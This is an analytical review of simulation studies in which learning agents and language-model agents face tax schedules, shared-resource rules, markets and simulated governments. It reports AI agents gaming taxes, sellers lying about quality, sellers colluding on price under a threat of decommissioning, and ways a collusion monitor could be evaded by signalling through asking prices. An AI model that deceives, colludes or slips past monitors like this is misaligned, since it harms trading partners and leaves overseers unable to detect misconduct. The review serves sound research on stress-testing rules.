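The utilitarian column is the fairer comparison, because Zheng and colleagues set up the Saez formula with weights that favour low incomes, much like the utilitarian measure, and the formula is not designed to maximise equality times productivity. They also tested a schedule based on US federal rates, which often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The 8.6% may therefore overstate the planner's lead over the best alternative. In one further ten-agent layout, the planner's lead over the US schedule on that measure was not statistically significant.

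The 2021 paper used a better Saez baseline, which may explain the drop from 16% to 12% between the two versions. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity by regression, fitting a line to 30,000 recent incomes and tax rates. In 2021, they tried a range of elasticities and kept the one that produced the most welfare. With four agents, the best value was about 3, while a regression on the same economy gave about 0.87.

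They attribute much of this mismatch to trade. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their own incomes were nowhere near that bracket. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response does not affect another's income.

In the 2021 economy, the Saez tax produced less welfare with an elasticity of about 1 than with 3. A regression-based baseline would therefore have made the AI Economist's 2021 gain look larger, so the better tuning probably explains part of the drop in the gain from 2020 to 2021. It is unclear how much, because other things also changed. The taxed phase of training grew from 400 million steps to a billion. The 2020 version placed agents at random, while the 2021 version placed them according to skill. The 2020 planner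 also received the map as input, although pilot runs in 2021 suggested that this made no difference. Running the 2021 version with both baselines would show how much of the drop the tuning explains.

The planner's tax schedules look unlike textbook ones. With four agents in 2021, it set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common than under the alternatives, and incomes above 510 were 92% rarer. This pattern would fit agents that stop earning just before a higher rate begins. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates, which would be a serious drawback for a government that had to defend them.

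### How the workers gamed the tax

In the 2020 version, the most skilled agent learned to alternate between high and low incomes from one tax year to the next. High earners did the same in the 2021 version. Alternating saves tax when marginal rates fall as income rises. The table shows the tax on 200 coins earned over two years, before redistribution.

| Yearly tax schedule | 100 coins in each year | 0 coins, then 200 |
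|---|---|---|
| 40% on the first 100 coins, 20% above | 80 | 60 |
| 20% on the first 100 coins, 40% above | 40 | 60 |

Under the first schedule, a steady earner pays the 40% rate on 100 coins each year, while an agent that bunches its income pays it on only 100 coins in total. Under the second, the steady earner benefits from the low rate in both years, so bunching raises the total tax by 20 coins. In general, if *T*(*z*) is the tax on a yearly income of *z*, falling marginal rates make *T*(0) + *T*(2*z*) smaller than 2*T*(*z*), and rising rates make it larger.

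This is a loophole, because every year's tax is correct and yet the agent pays less than a steady earner with the same total income. The simulated world allows it because an agent can store untaxed wood and stone in one year and build houses with them in the next. The agents put the strategy together from ordinary moves such as gathering, selling and building. The programmers had not given them a "shift income" action, unlike those of the Greek firm, who included buying an amnesty as an action. The strategy could not have appeared in a model with a single tax year.

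Zheng and colleagues saw the behaviour in 2020 under both the Saez tax and the planner's own tax, which charged lower rates on some high incomes than on lower ones. The planner's tax still produced the most welfare, and they present this as evidence that it performs well despite gaming. But agents gamed the Saez tax too, so the ranking does not show how much the loophole reduced welfare. One way to find out would be to tax agents on their average income over two years. In the example, the bill would then be 80 coins however the agent timed its income. This would also close the loophole, unless agents could leave the system partway through the averaging period.

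Zheng and colleagues did not observe this gaming under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income, but this does not show that the schedule is hard to game. They measured gaming by comparing an agent's tax with what it would have owed on the same average income every year. When rates rise with income and stay the same from year to year, a steady income always incurs the least tax, so this measure can never show a saving.

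People also game a tax with rising rates by smoothing out an uneven income or splitting it among several taxpayers. At 20% on the first 100 coins and 40% above, one taxpayer with 200 coins owes 60, while two taxpayers with 100 each owe 40 in total. Simulated workers can smooth their income but can't split it, because they can't create a second taxpayer. They also can't choose which agent to pay, because the market matches offers by price and then by age.

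The simulation also makes bunching easier than it would be in reality, but less rewarding. It is easier because a year of double effort is no harder on the workers than two normal years, and they have no rent to pay in a year without income. Few employees could live like that, although the owner of a small company who decides when to draw an income might come close. Bunching is less rewarding because each agent in an economy of four gets back a quarter of whatever tax it pays, so a tax saving of 20 coins is worth only 15. In a country of millions, it would be worth almost the full 20.

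The workers may have missed subtler exploits. Zheng and colleagues trained each four-agent economy in the 2021 version ten times from different random starting points. If an exploit appears in none of ten independent runs, its chance of appearing in any one run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Does the method escape the Lucas critique?

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that people's behaviour under an old policy may not carry over to a new one. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt along with the tax.

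The claim is right about one important thing. A forecaster who assumes a fixed elasticity expects people to respond to a new tax schedule as they did to past ones. The simulated workers can instead adopt a new strategy, such as alternating between high and low incomes, when the schedule rewards it.

But the programmers still fix the workers' preferences and possible actions, so the critique still applies to both. Zheng and colleagues roughly calibrated skills and labour costs so that the trained agents' incomes resembled the US income distribution of 2018, which real people produced under the tax law of the time. Simulated workers with many different combinations of preferences, skills and costs could match that distribution and then respond quite differently to a new tax. The match is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if the tax changed.

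A bigger problem is that the agents cannot escape taxes in several ways that real people can. They cannot conceal income, because the program reads their coins directly, and they cannot move to a lower-tax jurisdiction, because there is only one. Each agent is exactly one taxpayer, so it cannot set up shell companies. The planner's goal is fixed, so a rich agent cannot lobby for an exemption.

All of these responses become more attractive as rates rise, so the model is least reliable for large tax increases. If people can hide or move income as well as work less, the income they declare is more sensitive to tax, and the Saez formula gives lower rates. A planner trained without these responses will therefore probably tax high incomes too heavily.

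Programmers can add missing actions, such as letting workers under-report and face audits, as the Greek firm did. The framework makes this fairly easy because the agents need no new behavioural rules. But each addition makes the search harder, and someone still has to think of it. Zheng and colleagues say that future simulations need to be larger and calibrated to real data, and they do not claim that their results are ready for use.

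Another limit is that a single neural network controls all the workers in both versions. They still behave differently because each acts on its own skill, location and stock of materials. Zheng and colleagues point out that when one agent learns a useful behaviour, the others can use it too, which speeds up training. But sharing a network weakens the stress test, because if that network misses an exploit, there is no other network with a different way of playing that might find it. Separate networks would take more computation to train, but they would better represent taxpayers and advisers who don't all think alike.

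### Errors in the simulation's numbers

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a policy trained by two-level learning still works when the simulation's numbers are wrong. It applies the method to the COVID-19 pandemic instead of tax. The agents are the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., and each chooses how strictly to restrict public life. The planner is the federal government, which sets a daily payment to residents, from $0 to $55. Payments reduce the economic damage of restrictions, which gives states a reason to be stricter.

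Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to data from 2020. When run with the real policies for early 2021, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. The trained policies scored 4.7% higher on federal welfare than the real ones, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. But the team trained these policies on a simulation built with data that no government had in March 2020.

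The researchers then changed how strongly restrictions affected unemployment and the spread of infection, and ran the trained policies again in each altered simulation. The trained policies still outperformed the real ones under most of these changes. They lost their advantage only when the effects on both unemployment and infection differed strongly from the original estimates.

This is useful evidence that the trained policies do not fail as soon as an estimate is slightly off, which would be dangerous. Trott and colleagues had chosen a simple type of policy so that people could interpret it, and they suggest that simple policies may also be more robust. But the states kept the behaviour they had learned in the original simulation, so the check did not test whether they could learn to exploit the altered one. Changing these numbers also could not reveal an interaction missing from the model.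 Infections in this model never cross state lines, so no state can relax its restrictions and leave its neighbours to deal with the consequences.

A similar check for a tax would vary the workers' skills, the effort their work takes and how much they value money, and retrain them each time. If the planner's tax still did better than the Saez tax in every case, the result would depend much less on the calibration, though it would still depend on the list of actions.

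### Language models as taxpayers

Language models can describe trusts, tax havens and deferred pay, but agents built on them can use these to avoid tax only if the simulation offers suitable actions. The workers in *LLM Economist* choose only how much to work, so they could at most shift their work from one time to another.

A better test would give language-model taxpayers several tax years, a choice of what income to declare, and the ability to set up a second taxpayer. Falling marginal rates would be a good first trial, because the exploit is known and its value is easy to calculate. If the taxpayers never discover that they can save 20 coins by bunching their income, their failure to find a loophole in a more complicated tax would be poor evidence that it has none.

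## Rules for shared resources tested on simulated users

Many people can draw on a common-pool resource such as a fishery, and each person's harvest leaves less for the rest. Unlike a taxpayer, who takes money from the treasury by using a loophole, a fisher who uses one takes fish from the other fishers. Fishers who do this may together destroy the stock.

Suppose five people fish a lake whose remaining stock doubles every month. If one of them catches an extra ton, the lake holds two tons less the next month. If the five share that loss equally, each loses 0.4 tons, so the one who took the extra ton gains 0.6 tons overall while the other four lose 1.6 tons between them. All five have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, they empty the lake.

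Real communities often avoid this. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's main findings on how they do it. In communities that kept their resources, people monitored use, punished offenders in graduated steps, and made rules at several levels. Ostrom's principles also include letting the people bound by a rule take part in changing it. Researchers have tested only some of these rules in simulations.

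### Agents that learned to overharvest

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), learning agents collect apples on a grid. An apple is more likely to grow back on an empty spot when more apples remain within two squares. The chance per time step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. It is zero with none nearby, so an area stripped of apples stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps.

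Agents can also keep one another from collecting apples by firing a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's points. Each agent learns independently from the apples it collects, whereas the AI Economist's workers all shared one neural network.

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that the group collects per time step.
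- Equality is one minus the Gini index of the agents' totals.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A group that strips the map at a steady pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100, while one that harvests evenly throughout scores about 500.
- Peace is the average number of agents still in the game.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, agents were clumsy for about the first 900 games, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting, and soon they were stripping the map by about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games they began to use the beam on each other, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples recovered, and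 efficiency ended slightly above its starting level.

These phases show that a result can depend heavily on when a test stops. A researcher who stopped after 800 games would have concluded that unrestricted harvesting was safe, when the agents had not yet learned to harvest well.

Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and these often exhausted the apples before the game ended. The comparison tests a rule because the agents learn in the same way and only the power to exclude others changes. With that power, harvesting was more sustainable, but peace fell steadily. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who generally depleted the rest of the map. When all agents had the beam and walls left each region a single entrance, inequality rose because the first agent to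 learn to guard a region could keep most of the apples for a long time.

Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam, no matter how many others used it. But the average agent collected the most when seven agents didn't use it. The apples survived, but each agent's best response left the group worse off than it could have been.

All these agents played with partners that had learned alongside them, and the Go programs showed that good results against familiar opponents may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Melting Pot, a 2021 collection of multi-agent environments that includes apple-harvesting tasks, tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

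### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a simulation called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to give five language-model agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the program reveals all five catches, and the agents discuss them. They can agree on a quota, but nothing enforces it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

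The group can take half of the current stock without shrinking it. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 for each of the five fishers. If one fisher takes 30 while the others take 10 each, the 30 tons left grow back to only 60, and the safe catch falls to 6 tons each. If the four take 10 each again and the fifth takes 20, they empty the lake. The fifth fisher has then caught 50 tons in two months, but would have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month.

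One fisher can also exploit the others without depleting the lake. If one takes 30 tons a month and the other four respond by cutting their catches to 5 tons each, the total stays at 50 and the lake refills every month. Over a year, the greedy fisher catches 360 tons and the others catch 60 each. A test that measured only survival would give this community a perfect score, so GovSim also measures equality and total gain.

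Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two mathematically equivalent versions, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories polluting a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), while most models never did. The models tested date from early 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

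### Collapse without an exploit

Agents in GovSim may exhaust a resource because they misjudge how much they can take, so a collapse doesn't show that anyone exploited the rules. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most each agent could take without shrinking the resource if all took the same amount. Average survival rose by four months. Llama-3-70B, which had always collapsed the fishery in the first month, now survived all five runs there, although it still failed immediately in the pasture.

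The added sentence works much like a recommended quota that nobody enforces. If greed had caused most of the collapses, a recommendation alone would probably not have helped this much.

Removing the monthly discussion is a clearer test of a rule. When Piatti and colleagues did this with the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. Average survival time fell by only about a month, which could be due to chance.

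Newer models can also deplete a resource without gaining from it. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four agents meet their electricity needs partly from a shared reserve that refills over time. They can't communicate or make rules. The researchers varied how quickly the reserve refills but not the institution, so the experiment tests the models. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all three took only five to seven rounds to draw the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest.

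Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, although each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity supply going. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users who valued service in each round at 95% of service in the round before would have sustained the reserve. The agents behaved more like users who care far less about the future, and they damaged their own later supply.

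Better forecasts might be enough for users who deplete a resource because they misjudge the future, but users who profit from depletion need limits or penalties. A simulation in which agents destroy the resource by mistake is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule would stop users who cheat competently.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues added a deliberately selfish user to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The four had three months to establish a custom before the newcomer joined, and it couldn't see that history. Its prompt described someone who only wants to make money, doesn't care whether any fish are left, and is willing to break rules. The table compares these runs with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. Gain is the average harvest per agent, and equality is scored out of 100.

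| Version | Runs that survived | Months survived | Gain | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71.4 → 81.0 | 98.0 → 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 57.9 → 11.5 | 94.7 → 86.7 |
| Pollution | 2 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 68.8 → 12.0 | 90.5 → 42.7 |
| All three | 53.3% → 33.3% | 9.3 → 6.6 | 66.0 → 34.8 | 94.4 → 71.7 |

The fall in the overall survival rate comes from three runs, one in the pasture and two on the river. If the newcomer made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in nearly half of such comparisons. The other columns are stronger evidence of harm. On the river, communities lasted only 3.4 months on average, so most collapsed almost as soon as the newcomer arrived.

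The fishery survived all five runs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 45%. The evidence may be weaker still, because this calculation assumes independent runs, and Piatti and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which tends to make runs alike. Average gain in the fishery was higher with the newcomer, perhaps because the ordinary agents had left fish they could safely have caught.

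The researchers also changed the residents' prompt to say that they cared about their village and its people, which makes it harder to isolate the newcomer's effect. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules and changed only how the prompt described the agents' relations. Agents described as having friendlier relations generally used the resource more sustainably than those described as hostile. This suggests that the change to the residents' prompt could also have affected the result.

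The newcomer was also a weak adversary. It was instructed to be selfish but, unlike the Go attackers, wasn't trained to exploit the group it faced. In one run it took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after the residents talked to it. A trained attacker might have learned to promise restraint and keep overharvesting, or to find the largest catch the others would accommodate. The experiment shows that a crude defector can wreck some unenforced agreements, but it can't show that the agreements that survived would withstand a skilled attacker.

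### Giving one user more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, made one user more dangerous by changing the rules. Four agents share a pool of up to $120. What they leave doubles each round, up to the same limit, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In each round an agent that takes *z* dollars receives a payoff of

*z*/3 + (what everyone leaves)/4.

Taking another $3 therefore earns the taker $1 but reduces its share of what remains by $0.75, a net gain of $0.25. The other three also lose $0.75 each, or $2.25 in total, so the group loses more than the taker gains, as in the lake.

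Borah compared four sets of rules:

- **Equal:** all four agents choose at the same time, and each may take up to $30.
- **Boss:** one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit.
- **King:** the last agent has no limit and may take everything that remains.
- **Lying king:** the king also tells the others how large the pool is before they choose, and may lie.

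The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each combination.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment tests rules because the same model plays every role while the order of moves, the limit and the information change. Average survival fell from 90% under equal rules to 47% with a boss, 23% with a king and 13% with a lying king. No model did better as the powerful agent gained more options. The drop from king to lying king is the least certain, since it reflects three fewer survivals among 30 runs. With o3, the pool lasted longer on average under the lying king, although it reached the final round less often.

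The powerful agent had no instruction to be greedy, so the rule change alone produced behaviour that the equal game had not revealed. The clearest case is GPT-5, which kept the pool from running out in every run as a boss and in no run as a king. A regulator who had tested it only with the $30 limit would not have learned how it behaves without one.

In some successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share. This is a sensible strategy when the game is about to end, because there is no future stock to protect. Such behaviour may not be a concern for a fishery that will stay open indefinitely, but it is a real concern if a fishing licence is about to expire.

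The choice of measure also affects which behaviour looks best. Because agents share in what they leave behind, the group earns the most, $1,440 over 12 rounds, if nobody takes anything. Borah's efficiency score, adapted from GovSim, gives a perfect score for taking $60 a round. Under equal rules, GPT-5 got a perfect efficiency score but earned $925, less than the $1,052 earned by GPT-4o, which scored 0.81.

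Even in the equal game, the quota was loose enough that four users taking $30 each could empty the pool in one round. A limit of $15 each would make collapse impossible in this model, since at least $60 would always remain and double back to $120. Simple arithmetic shows this, so simulations would be more useful for testing whether users can get around the limit, for instance by hiding part of their catch or registering a second boat, neither of which Borah's agents can do.

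### Leaders without power and laws with force

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim's fishery. Candidates present agendas, and the winner guides the discussion, but each agent still chooses its own catch. In one sample election, the candidates ranged from an altruist to a competitive agent. A voter chose the altruist because she had the most detailed plan, with monthly assessments, quotas and penalties.

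An election of this kind changes the rules but does little to stop a determined defector. A greedy fisher can vote for the quota and then ignore it, because the leader cannot enforce it.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets agents make their own laws. Five agents share a lake that works much like GovSim's, but each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when those run out it leaves the game permanently. Agents propose laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose penalties, move money or expel members. The simulation runs each proposal on a copy of the fishery and shows the agents a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the simulation applies the law automatically in every later round.

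Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without this power to make laws. When the lake could easily feed everyone, 75% of communities with laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.211 after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons, so it is suggestive at best. When fish were scarce, laws made no significant difference. In the harshest version, where the lake could not feed all five, only one of 40 communities with laws succeeded.

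Rehm then made three separate changes to the harshest version. Two changed the rules. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units raised success to 27.5%, and letting a single agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, although the second increase could be due to chance. The third change let the agents reason at length before acting, which also raised success to 27.5%.

The treasury and longer reasoning each produced 11 successes, but Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the community expelled some of its members. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved expulsions. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful communities kept all five members.

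The most useful finding for a stress test is that voters' approval of expulsion laws depended on whether the preview named someone. Across the three versions without these changes, agents proposed 2,171 laws. Catch limits made up 46.6% of them, and voters approved about a third of those. Laws whose preview named someone for expulsion made up another 16.9%, but voters approved only 1.6% of those. Expulsion proposals passed more often if they applied only under conditions that had not yet arisen, because the preview then showed no expulsion.

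Rehm tested whether the delay caused the difference by taking one law from an earlier run and changing when its expulsion clause would take effect. Voters approved the law 8.3% of the time when the preview named a member who would be expelled immediately, and 54.7% when the expulsion would come later. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern.

This exploits the voting procedure. The preview is meant to help members judge what a law will do to them, and a proposer can defeat that purpose by delaying the harm. The exploit works even on voters who understand the law. In two-thirds of the ballots on the delayed version, voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations. When Rehm replaced the summary with the law's full code, approval of the delayed version fell to 35.4%, compared with 4.2% for the immediate one.

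When the ballot named the agent that the delayed law would later expel, approval of the law fell from 54.7% to 32.6%, mostly because agents stopped voting for their own expulsion. Approval fell by 38.6 percentage points among agents who were named and by 5.5 points among those who saw someone else named. This was only a partial fix, because an adversary who wanted to expel one rival could still expect to lose few of the other agents' votes.

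Rehm measured this weakness by editing a law, but the results don't show that agents delayed expulsions to win votes. The next test would be to reward an agent for getting a rival expelled, let it rewrite its proposals after each defeat, and see whether it learns to use the delay.

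## Language-model agents in simulated markets and governments

The fishers in GovSim could discuss anything, but their only action was to choose how many tons of fish to catch. Some other simulations let language-model agents describe their actions in words, so an agent can try something the programmers didn't list. The simulation then needs a way to determine what that action does.

### How a generative agent works

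Many simulations of this kind borrow from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to run the 25 inhabitants of a small simulated town. A language model does not remember earlier requests, so their design adds four parts around it:

- **Memory:** the program records what the agent sees and does as short dated sentences.
- **Retrieval:** the full record soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt. Before each decision, the program scores every entry for how recent it is, how important it seemed, and how closely it relates to the current situation. The entries with the highest combined scores go into the prompt.
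- **Reflection:** from time to time, the model draws general conclusions from recent entries, and the program stores these as new memories. A seller with a record of ten sales might conclude that buyers never check quality.
- **Planning:** the model writes a rough plan, breaks it into smaller steps, and revises it when something unexpected happens.

Memory and reflection are important in a stress test because they let an agent turn a lucky accident into a strategy within a few rounds, whereas a reinforcement learner may need thousands of games. Most studies of markets and governments use only part of the design, usually memory and some form of planning.

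In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) let agents describe their actions in free text. A component called the game master reads each action, determines its outcome and updates the shared state of the world.

Suppose a government must hold a public tender for any purchase above $100,000, and an agent writes that its ministry will make two purchases of $60,000 each. If the game master allows both without a tender, the test has found a loophole. If it adds an alert auditor to the story, the rule looks robust. The written rule doesn't determine which of these happens, so the result depends partly on the game master. When agents choose from a fixed list of actions, anyone can calculate what an exploit gains, but the test can only find exploits that the list allows.

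### Sellers who can lie about quality

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a fixed list. In their online market, TruthMarketTwin, only the seller knows a product's quality before the sale. The language model GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. The platform fixes prices according to the advertised quality, so sellers can earn more by overstating it.

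| Quality made | Quality advertised | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

In one version of the market, buyers can only rate sellers. The other version adds warrants, which let a seller stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who receives a fake can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss instead of a $6 profit. If buyers challenge fakes with probability *p*, a seller earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars from a fake sold under warrant. This is less than the $4 profit from an honest sale once *p* exceeds 25%.

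The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. The model and the basic payoffs stayed the same, so this comparison tests the rule. Sellers earned more with warrants even though they cheated less, partly because they spent about 92% of their production budget, compared with 64% under ratings alone.

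But warrants are optional, so a seller can cheat without offering one. The published totals show no forfeited stakes, since the 14 fakes earned sellers exactly $6 each and buyers lost exactly $4 on each. Either the cheats avoided warrants, or nobody successfully challenged a cheat, or the totals leave out forfeited stakes. The fall in fraud may therefore come from the threat of a penalty, or from the longer prompt that describes it, rather than from penalties actually paid.

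The market was also an unfair test of ratings. Buyers had more than enough money to buy all the goods, and every listed product sold in every run, so even a seller with terrible ratings lost no sales.

Because everything sells, a seller's best strategy is to spend its $18 budget on nine low-quality products, advertise them all as high quality, and earn $54 a round. Ten sellers doing this for ten rounds would earn $5,400, more than four times what the simulated sellers made under ratings alone. The simulated sellers could not know that everything would sell, because they were told in their prompt that buyers had limited money. But they were still weak adversaries, so the count of 14 fakes is a poor guide to how many a determined cheat would sell under the warrant rule.

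Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but their prompt showed them how. Under its rules, they could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, and it included a calculation of the profit from selling a fake. It also gave sellers the option to reset their reputations.

Lei and colleagues also interviewed every seller in every round, offering a dishonest option A and an honest option B. All sellers chose to cheat in a hypothetical final round, and 63.4% of answers favoured erasing a bad reputation. These answers are weaker evidence than behaviour. The question about erasing a reputation described every seller as having earned bad reviews through fraud, whether or not it had. During the simulation, sellers reset their reputations 10.6 times per run, out of 100 seller turns. The paper also gives a second figure for fakes under ratings alone, 131.6 listings per run, and does not explain why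 it differs from the first figure, 45.8.

The researchers applied financial pressure by posting one of three worrying messages in a channel for sellers. The table shows the average number of fakes sold per run.

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

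Sellers could message each other in these runs but not in the earlier ones, so comparing these figures with the earlier 45.8 doesn't show that pressure reduced fraud. Comparing the two columns is fairer. Warrants almost eliminated fakes under two of the messages but made little difference under the message about a price war. The size of each gap is uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

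Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants work less well when competition reduces profit margins. But the messages did not change any fee, price or debt in the simulation, so any such effect could have come only from what the sellers believed. Testing the effect of actual financial pressure would require changing the payoffs.

### Who gets the gain from trade

Trading rules can also move money between buyers and sellers without anyone lying. In Chupilkin's comparison of trading rules, the market realised almost the same share of the possible gain whether sellers named the prices (66.5%) or buyers did (66.2%). But buyers received 83.7% of the realised gain when sellers named the prices and 14.3% when buyers did.

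A regulator who looked only at efficiency would see little difference between these two rules, but traders would care a great deal about the choice. Oddly, the side that set the prices gave most of the gain to the other side. When sellers set prices, they charged less than the 65 to 70 at which supply matches demand, so some could probably have earned more by raising their prices. Each market lasted only five periods, which gave them little time to learn this.

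Chupilkin also told buyers in the prompt not to bid more than a good was worth to them, and the program lowered any bid above that value. Because buyers could not exploit a rule by overbidding, the comparison shows how these models trade under each rule but gives little evidence about which rule best resists abuse.

### Sellers who coordinate

Sellers can sometimes gain by colluding to keep prices high, which the usual measure of exploitability leaves out.

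Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, put five sellers and five buyers in a market for 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. GPT-4.1 ran the agents in the comparisons below. The agents kept notes from earlier rounds and a written strategy they could revise. The researchers varied whether sellers could message one another, whether a monitor read the messages, and whether a chief executive demanded higher prices.

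| Conditions for sellers | Average price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and a demanding chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| All three | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers tried to coordinate more often when they could send messages. The prompt did not suggest using messages to collude, but Agrawal and colleagues expected the messaging channel itself to act as a hint.

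The sellers' coordination was less clearly a successful exploit. Average profit was lower with messages, though the difference could be due to chance. If all ten agents had traded at $90 in every round, sellers would have earned $1,500, so they missed many sales in every version. However, the sellers who coordinated did turn more of their high asking prices into profit near the end.

Price alone is weak evidence of collusion here. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but it is only the midpoint between what a lot is worth to sellers ($80) and to buyers ($100). All five sellers and all five buyers would be willing to trade at any price in that range. The sellers' messages and written reasoning are better evidence of an attempt to coordinate.

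The most useful part of the experiment for testing a rule is the monitor, another language model that scored the sellers' messages for collusion. Sellers received a warning that they could lose their licences, and after a top score the program limited all their messages to five characters. Average prices fell by about $4.

The monitor made almost no difference once the chief executive's message was added. In it, the chief executive told sellers that management tracked their average price per sale and would decommission them if their margins were not healthy. The message steered sellers strongly and rewarded high prices rather than total profit. Even so, the result shows that a monitoring rule that works on sellers with ordinary instructions can fail when sellers are threatened.

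The monitor read only messages, so a skilled seller could also get around it by signaling through asking prices, which other sellers could see. Even the restricted messages were long enough to carry a price, since "96.50" has exactly five characters.

Language-model sellers can also keep prices high without sending each other messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found this with agents that had no instruction to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that small changes to the prompt substantially altered how far prices rose above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a plain instruction to avoid collusion and found that pricing agents were sensitive to it. Firms could use such an instruction to help them obey the law, but those that want high prices could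 leave it out.

The mix of models also affects collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), only a market in which every firm used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical models. A regulator who simulates a market with copies of one model may therefore overestimate collusion in a market where firms use many models.

### Corruption in simulated governments

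Vedanta and Kumaraguru moved from markets to whole governments. Each agent is an institution, such as a treasury, a court or a parliament, with its own goals and powers. The researchers compared three structures:

- The "communist" template has 21 institutions and concentrates power in the executive.
- The "socialist" template has 23, including an elected parliament, a planning commission and labour bodies with a formal role in policy.
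- The "US federal" template has 28, divided among separate branches.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru stress that these labels describe stylised scenarios and that the results are not evidence about real countries. They ran six models 8 to 12 times under each template. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored 28,112 transcript segments for corruption. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one segment of "core" corruption, which includes bribery, fraud, theft and favouritism.

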